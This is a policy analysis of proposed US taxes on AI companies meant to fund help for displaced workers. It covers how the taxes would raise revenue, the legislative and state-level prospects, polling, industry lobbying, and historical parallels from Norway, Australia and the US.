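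Small equal payments do little to make up for a lost job. If the example firm's ten workers found new jobs at $50,000, they would lose a combined $300,000 of pay a year, and $1,000 each would restore $10,000 of it. A basic income of $1,000 a month would do far more but cost $4.1 trillion a year, more than 60% of the federal revenue expected in 2030. Columbia Gorge News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that taxes on "relevant companies" could finance a basic income, but such taxes could not raise enough at the companies' present sales.

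Cutting payroll tax would make employing people cheaper and reduce the advantage of machines. It would raise the take-home pay of people in work, but do nothing for those who have lost their jobs unless it led employers to hire them. Payroll taxes also raise far more than corporate taxes, at $1.8 trillion against $404 billion in 2026, according to Congressional Budget Office figures given by Bloomberg Government. Each percentage point off the 15.3% rate would cost about $118 billion a year, about as much as Anthropic's and OpenAI's current sales combined.

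Retraining can miss the people who need it most. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed a tax credit for employers that covers 30% of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year, according to Fortune (2026). The credit would give employers no reason to train people they had just dismissed. In randomised trials, programmes that train people for a particular industry with employers' help have raised earnings by more than a tenth. Those trials covered low-wage workers, so they are a weaker guide to what would help a displaced accountant.

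In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg, the founder of DuckDuckGo, proposes collecting the tax before deciding exactly how to spend the revenue. He argues that new jobs may come too late, or go to other people, and that supporting millions of displaced workers will be expensive. Saving $3.5 billion a year for five years would provide $25,000 each for about 700,000 people. The money would be ready when layoffs came, though Congress would have to resist spending it earlier.

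Tax revenue can also fund AI itself. *Taxing AI to serve public good* (O'Neil, 2025) lists grid upgrades, open-source models and AI safety research among the possible uses, alongside unemployment insurance and worker training. It compares this with the US petrol tax that pays for highways. The public may benefit from all of these uses, but displaced workers would gain little from grid upgrades.

### When slowing automation shrinks the gains

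Gordon and Patel argue that an AI tax cannot both slow AI sharply and raise a lot of money, because a sharp drop in AI use leaves less to tax. Whether the country loses much depends on which uses disappear.

Suppose three firms each employ ten workers at $80,000, and AI could do the work for $200,000 at the first firm, $500,000 at the second and $850,000 at the third. Each firm compares the price of the AI with the $861,200 it spends on its workers' wages and payroll tax. If the workers find other jobs worth their old pay, the gain to share is the $800,000 of wages minus the price of the AI.

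| Tax on AI | Firms that automate | Jobs cut | Gain to share | Tax raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 30 | $850,000 | $0 |
| 3% | First and second | 20 | $900,000 | $21,000 |
| 50% | First and second | 20 | $900,000 | $350,000 |
| 100% | First only | 10 | $600,000 | $200,000 |

A 3% tax increases the total gain because it stops the third firm from automating. That firm would have automated only to save payroll tax, with AI that cost $50,000 more than its workers' wages. At 100%, the second firm also keeps its workers, so the country loses a $300,000 gain and the tax raises less than at 50%. If the displaced workers could not find equally good jobs, the gains from automation would be smaller throughout, and so would the loss from slowing it. The example also leaves out that high rates would give developers less reason to build better AI.

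A tax on AI sales raises the most money when companies buy the most AI, which may not be when workers need the most help. At its starting rates, H.R. 10044 would raise a few billion dollars a year if AI fell short of expectations, and $42 billion a year if AI sales reached $1.4 trillion, even without mass layoffs.

A tax rate tied to unemployment would work worst if heavy job losses were concentrated in a few occupations. If 200,000 translators and call centre workers lost their jobs, US unemployment would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, and the tax rate might not change at all. Employing all of them at $70,000 each would cost $14 billion a year, four times what a 3% tax would raise from Anthropic and OpenAI.

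### Raising the same sum from broader taxes

The next table compares four tax increases at two sizes, one raising $3.5 billion a year and the other $340 billion. It assumes that nobody changes their behaviour, which is least realistic for the largest increases. The consumption tax would apply to everything households buy, which is about two-thirds of a $32 trillion economy.

| Tax | To raise $3.5 billion | To raise $340 billion | Who would mostly pay |
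|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales | 3% | 288% | AI users and the companies' owners |
| Corporate income tax | From 21% to 21.2% | From 21% to 39% | Shareholders, with some cost to workers |
| Payroll tax | From 15.3% to 15.33% | From 15.3% to 18.2% | Workers |
| New consumption tax | 0.02% | 1.6% | Everyone who spends, including owners of existing wealth |

The broad taxes need much lower rates because their bases are large. Together, the corporate and consumption taxes also reach the gain from automation whether it becomes profit or lower prices.

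A consumption tax takes a larger share of income from poor households, which spend most of what they earn, but using the revenue for equal payments to all residents can reverse this. With a 1.6% tax that funds $1,000 per resident, a family of four that spends $80,000 a year pays $1,280 and receives $4,000. Someone living alone who spends $500,000 pays $8,000 and receives $1,000. Households that spend less than $62,500 per person a year come out ahead.

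Gordon and Patel would rather strengthen taxes on capital income. They worry about a "fiscal illusion", in which voters believe a small tax on AI has solved a problem that only larger taxes can solve. The Tax Foundation would rely more on taxing consumption, reform unemployment insurance and treat spending on worker training more generously. Wamhoff and colleagues would start with existing taxes on corporations and wealthy investors, though they also set out options for taxing AI itself.

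A dedicated tax is still useful because, unlike a broad one, it discourages firms from automating when they save almost nothing, as with the third firm above, and makes AI companies pay towards the harm their products do. A higher corporate tax, for example, would fall equally on a firm that had automated and one that had hired a hundred people. The Senate Finance Committee paper on data centres treats its excise tax as an addition to broader tax increases, and an AI tax could hardly raise enough to replace them.

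## Whether such taxes would be adopted

There is a strong argument that no legislature will ever pass any of these taxes. A 3% tax would cost Anthropic about $2 billion a year at its present sales and raise about $6 per US resident, so the company has good reason to fight it, while few voters would notice if it failed. AI companies can afford that fight. They can also warn that a tax would give China the lead in AI, which senators can't easily disprove. People who want a tax disagree about what to tax and split their support among rival bills. Legislators may refuse a tax at first because the harm is uncertain, and by the time mass layoffs show that one is needed, the owners of AI may be too rich and well connected to defeat.

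Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reported on 25 September that Senator Sanders's three-month-old bill had no co-sponsors, and neither did the bill Senator Kelly had introduced the day before. In a Gallup survey in August, 27% of respondents worried that technology could soon make their job obsolete, so most people have no personal stake.

But the harm from automation can be concentrated too. When an insurer replaces a call centre with software, a few hundred people lose most of their income at once, and unions exist to organise such people. AFSCME, a large union of public employees, backs Representative Casar's bill, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Britain, France and other countries have passed taxes on digital services that only a few very large companies pay, although American trade threats have since weakened some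 of these taxes.

### The new Congress

Democrats won the House and the Senate in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to an Associated Press report published by KSL, *Schumer says Democrats will launch majority with bills on stock trading*. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with them. President Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including at least 11 Republican senators.

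Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said in June that the push to tax AI companies was "not bad", according to Jacob Fulton of Roll Call. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, said that if the country taxed AI "it goes elsewhere". A tax based on where the customer is would largely address his objection, but it is harder to explain than the objection.

Republicans who distrust the technology companies could still help pass an AI tax. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible coalitions, one of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to restrain the companies, and one of pragmatists from both parties who want to speed up adoption. An AI tax would need the first coalition, which so far has agreed on little more than measuring the problem. Two Republicans co-sponsored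 the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would track AI layoffs, and one of them, Jon Husted of Ohio, lost his seat in November. The new Democratic senators include winners in Kansas, Iowa, South Carolina and Texas, who may be wary of any new tax.

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending changes by a simple majority instead of 60 votes. Both chambers first pass a budget resolution, which needs no presidential signature and instructs committees to change revenue or spending by set amounts. Senate debate on the resulting bill is limited to 20 hours. But under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget or only one incidental to its purpose, and keeping that provision takes 60 votes. The bill also can't change Social Security or add to deficits after the period the budget covers, which is usually ten years.

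Most AI taxes would fit these rules, since their main purpose is to raise money. But the Tax Foundation expects Senator Warner's bill to lose revenue every year from 2034. If those losses continued after the ten years, Congress would have to pair the bill with something that raised money, such as Senator Wyden's excise tax. Using the proceeds of an AI tax to cut payroll tax, the most direct way to make workers cheaper to employ, would probably count as a change to Social Security and so be ruled out.

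| Proposal | Introduced | Would it fit reconciliation? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders: half of AI companies' shares | June | The transfer of shares perhaps; the duties of directors and the forced break-ups probably not |
| Warner: no expensing for AI data centres | July | Yes, if other revenue covers any later losses |
| Wyden: no expensing, and an excise tax | Plan published, draft bill due in the autumn | Yes |
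| Casar: tax on tokens or AI sales | August | The tax and the job grants probably |
| Salinas: tax on data centre electricity | August | Yes |
| Kelly: taxes on advertising, AI usage and excess profits | September | The taxes and higher unemployment benefits probably |

All the bills in the table expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House, although the Senate can replace the text of a House bill with its own. Wyden's position will improve most, because he is the top Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which writes the Senate's tax bills, and is in line to chair it.

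Reconciliation does not remove the president's veto. In January 2016 a Republican Congress used it to send President Obama a repeal of much of his health care law. Obama vetoed it, as its supporters expected, but they learned what the Byrd rule would allow. A year later they had a Republican president, but repeal still fell one vote short in the Senate.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has a similar plan for taxes. *Schumer Lays Out Senate Democrats' 2027 Agenda* (Rainey, 2026) quotes his promise on 7 December to use "every tool we have, including reconciliation". AI regulation is at the top of his list for later in 2027. The tax overhaul comes last, and Schumer wants it ready for a Democratic president in 2029, after the party's candidates comment on it during the 2028 campaign. According to *Schumer's Project 2029* (Nichols, 2026), the overhaul's main goal is to shift the tax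 burden from labour to capital, which is closer to the general capital taxes that Gordon and Patel prefer than to a tax on AI. Schumer retires in early 2029, so another leader would have to pass it.

Neither account of his agenda includes a special tax on AI, and neither do the AI bills that Democrats described to Reuters after the election. Those bills cover electricity costs, independent testing of advanced models and companies' liability for harm. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, predicts steep odds for any of them because Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. On 6 November Trump said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI.

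Trump might accept some kinds of public claim on AI profits. He has discussed voluntary stakes in AI companies, and since the election he has suggested working with Democrats. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that Congress could also attach an AI measure to a bill it must pass every year. Mills thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that the probability of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate". But he was talking about regulation, and a tax would also have to overcome many Republicans' general opposition to tax increases, so its chances before 2029 are considerably worse.

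### The states

States can act without the president, but many have been subsidising AI companies to attract them. Ramzanali lists state sales tax exemptions and local property tax reductions among the subsidies behind the AI boom. A data centre company can choose another state far more easily than another country, so the fear of losing investment deters state legislatures more than Congress. In 2025 Ohio's legislature voted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the change. Minnesota ended its exemption for large data centres' electricity and added a yearly fee, but it also extended the exemption for their equipment.

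Maryland has gone furthest towards taxing technology companies' sales. In 2021 its legislature overrode the governor's veto to enact a tax on digital advertising, with rates from 2.5% to 10% depending on the seller's worldwide revenue. Trade groups sued within days. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the part of the law that stopped companies from mentioning the tax on customers' bills.

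Opponents of Maryland's tax also rely on the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which would be a problem for any state token tax. Congress passed it in 1998 as a three-year pause and made it permanent in 2016. It bars states and cities from taxing internet access, and from taxing electronic commerce in ways that don't apply to the same trade offline. If a state taxed a chatbot's legal advice but not a lawyer's, an AI company could argue that the tax was discriminatory. A sales tax on all services would avoid the problem, but voters would then also pay it on haircuts and accounting.

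Opponents of AI taxes have tried to stop states from adopting them. The House version of the 2025 tax law would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, and the ban also covered special taxes and fees on AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove its own version of the ban. ALEC's model law would ban special taxes on AI in each state that adopts it.

### What voters support

Pollsters have found majorities for taxing AI, but their questions vary widely and several of the sponsors want such a tax. Ramzanali cites two surveys, one for Project 270 and one for Working Families Power, a progressive organisation. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, tested a tax on AI companies with four different uses for the money. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* and InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits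 grows* (2026) both describe a survey about the Sanders plan by the research firm Verasight. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* reports the answers of a separate sample, which chose from a list of policies. JUST Capital, a nonprofit that polls people about how companies behave, published *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*.

| Sponsor and date | Sample | Question | Support |
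|---|---|---|---|
| JUST Capital | Americans nationally | Should Americans benefit financially from AI wealth? | 65% |
| Project 270, October 2026 | Registered voters in presidential battleground states | New taxes on AI and big technology companies | 64% |
| Working Families Power, June 2026 | Working-class voters | Tax on "large corporations that replace workers with AI", to support workers | 69% |
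| Data for Progress | Voters | Tax on AI companies for job training, or for job creation | 74% for each |
| Data for Progress | Voters | The same tax for a basic income | 59% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Make AI companies transfer half their shares to a public fund | 69% |
| Verasight, 3–8 June 2026 | 1,000 adults | Choose policies from a list, including a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay a dividend | 39.9% chose it |

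The first two rows show that people like the general idea, and the rest are more specific. Support drops when a tax is offered alongside other policies. In Verasight's second survey, where respondents could choose several policies, the tax and dividend came first, but free retraining followed at 37.3%, and the margin of error was 3.1 points. Only 8.7% wanted the government to do nothing. Any estimate of support for a token tax from these figures would be a guess because, as reported, none of the questions covers tokens, a tax rate, or paying more for AI.

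Support also depends on how the money is spent. It is 15 points lower when the money goes to a basic income instead of job creation, which suggests that Casar's jobs programme helps his proposal politically, whatever its economic merits. Naming Sanders as the sponsor lowers support for his share transfer from 69% to 64%, a small drop given that many voters dislike him.

The Next Web's article warns that wording can affect such poll results, and opponents have hardly begun to campaign. The largest survey tries to allow for this by giving respondents arguments on both sides. In it, the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP) and the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 56,000 people about 79 policies. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) finds no consensus on which policies an AI economy needs. The group warns that some policies large enough to address the problem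 face "an uphill battle" with the public.

Public support for taxing the rich can fade before a vote. In 2010 early polls in Washington State favoured an income tax on high earners, but 64% of voters rejected it after a campaign partly funded by Microsoft and Amazon executives. In 2021 the legislature instead passed a 7% tax on large capital gains, which falls heavily on people who have become rich from technology shares. Opponents put its repeal on the ballot in 2024, and 64% voted to keep it. By then the tax had funded schools and child care for a year, and its supporters were defending an existing tax.

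Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) write in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that public co-ownership of AI "now commands bipartisan consensus". The Verasight figures are some evidence of such a consensus among the public, but there was none among legislators in September, when no senator other than Sanders had signed his bill.

### What AI companies say and what they spend

The leaders of the two largest AI developers have said they would accept some redistribution. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that the government take 3% of the revenue from model use, to be "redistributed in some way", and acknowledged that this was against his economic interest. He wrote in January that extreme inequality would justify a more robust tax policy, and told other billionaires that if they didn't support a good version they would get "a bad version designed by a mob".

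Amodei's rate is the same as the starting rate on AI sales in Casar's bill. But when Osmonbekov asked Anthropic and OpenAI whether they supported the proposed taxes or public ownership, neither company answered. An executive can praise the principle of such a tax, but the company pays only if a particular bill passes.

In an April policy paper, OpenAI was open to higher taxes on corporate income and capital gains, and proposed a public wealth fund. Sam Altman agrees with Sanders that the public should have a stake in AI companies, though not a 50% stake. In May he said that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, which weakens the argument for acting soon. AI companies are generally more willing to support taxes on all businesses or on investors, or a small public stake on terms they help to set, than a tax on their own sales.

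The AI industry's political spending is mostly about regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee whose early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started 2026 with $70 million. It supports candidates who favour light national rules for AI. Common Dreams reported in August that four of the five candidates it had spent most on were Democrats. One of them, Jesse Jackson Jr., lost his Illinois primary after the group spent more than $1 million on him, while Melissa Bean won hers, also in Illinois. By helping moderates in Democratic primaries, the group can influence the party most likely to pass an AI tax without mentioning taxes. On the other side of the regulation debate, Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

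Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group aligned with Trump, in 2025. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, points out that this was his own money, not OpenAI's. The donation is still in tension with OpenAI's proposals, because Trump's veto is the largest obstacle to making any of them compulsory. Direct lobbying costs far less than elections. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million lobbying in Washington in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million.

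The industry's money has had mixed results. The companies have done well with the White House, whose accord of September 2026 relies on voluntary safeguards and grew out of language circulated by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They have done worse where legislators vote in public. Much of the industry wanted a ban on state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it in 2025. In November 2026, voters replaced a Congress friendly to AI companies with one that plans to investigate them.

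Accepting AI companies' money may also be becoming a liability for candidates. Casar urges Democrats to refuse it and predicts that AI donors will become as toxic as AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group. A poll described in Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) suggests that they already are in some states. If so, the companies' money could make a tax harder to defeat in an election while still helping the companies inside government.

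### Whether delay favours the companies

Casar argued in May that Congress should act before AI companies "become even wealthier and more powerful", Common Dreams reported. Two taxes on natural resources offer some evidence on whether he is right.

Norway's first large oil field, Ekofisk, began producing in 1971. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and in 1975 the Norwegian parliament added a special 25% tax on oil profits to the ordinary company tax. The companies objected, but they had already invested in fields they couldn't move. The operator at Ekofisk was American, so few Norwegian voters owned its shares. Norway has kept a special tax ever since and raised the rate well above 25%, and oil income later built the country's wealth fund.

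In May 2010, during a mining boom, Australian Prime Minister Kevin Rudd's government proposed a 40% tax on mining profits above a normal return. Mining companies spent about A$22 million on a campaign against it, and within eight weeks Rudd's party had replaced him. His successor, Julia Gillard, negotiated a weaker tax with the three largest miners, allowing them to deduct the market value of their existing mines. It raised A$126 million in its first six months, though the government had expected A$2 billion for the year. A new government repealed it in 2014.

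Both taxes targeted economic rent, but the two industries differed in political power when the taxes were proposed. Australian mining companies employed voters in marginal districts and had shareholders across the country, including many workers' pension funds. The companies also negotiated the details of the tax, which may have mattered more than the campaign, since the deduction for existing mines removed most of the revenue the tax could raise.

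AI in the United States resembles Norwegian oil in some ways. Anthropic and OpenAI earn little profit yet, so a profit tax would cost them little at first, and the chips and buildings they depend on are already in place. But the companies' backers can spend more on a single campaign than the Australian mining companies did. Index funds have also been buying Anthropic's shares for ordinary savers since its share sale in November, and each new listing adds people who would lose from a tax. Other countries, where most AI suppliers are foreign, are closer to Norway's position, except that Norway faced no threat of tariffs.

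An early start doesn't always lead to a tax, however. Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act when online shops were small and lawmakers wanted them to grow, and what began as temporary protection for a young industry now covers some of the largest companies in the world. Delay makes a tax less likely, but a shock that voters feel directly can outweigh it, as in 1980, when public anger about petrol prices helped Congress pass a windfall tax on American oil companies that had been rich and influential for decades.

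### Taxes that wait for unemployment

Some sponsors try to avoid acting too early or too late by writing a condition into the law. The rates in Casar's bill start low and rise with unemployment. A pure trigger would take effect only when unemployment crossed a threshold, such as the 5.5% that Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, has proposed.

Legislators who disagree about AI's effect on jobs can vote for the same conditional tax, because those who expect AI to create as many jobs as it destroys should expect the higher rates never to apply. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation said in June that the direst predictions about jobs "haven't really materialized", and on that view a conditional tax would cost almost nothing. An AI company that says the same in public would find it awkward to oppose one. O'Keefe and colleagues made a similar case for signing their windfall clause.

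A pure trigger gives up revenue to gain this advantage. With unemployment at 4.4%, a 5.5% trigger would leave the tax at zero until almost 2 million more people were out of work, and no money would have accumulated to help them. Casar's version collects some revenue from the start, so a legislator who doubts the forecasts can't assume it will collect nothing. Both a pure trigger and the rates in Casar's bill would also respond to ordinary recessions. US unemployment passed 5.5% during or soon after each of the last four recessions.

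Congress can also cancel a future tax before it takes effect. In 2010 it passed a tax on expensive employer health plans that would start in 2018. Employers and unions both disliked it, and Congress delayed it twice and then repealed it in 2019, before it had raised any money. An AI tax triggered by unemployment would face the same danger as unemployment neared the threshold, because companies would know they were about to pay and the economy would be weak. The tax would be safer if some group already depended on the revenue, as schools did in Washington State. A low starting rate that funded a jobs programme would create such a group, unlike a rate that stayed at zero until unemployment reached 5.5%.

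Opponents of a tax can also misjudge what they are agreeing to. The US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895. In 1909, senators who wanted to prevent a new one instead proposed a constitutional amendment authorizing one, expecting too few states to ratify it. Enough states had ratified it by 1913, and Congress passed an income tax that year.
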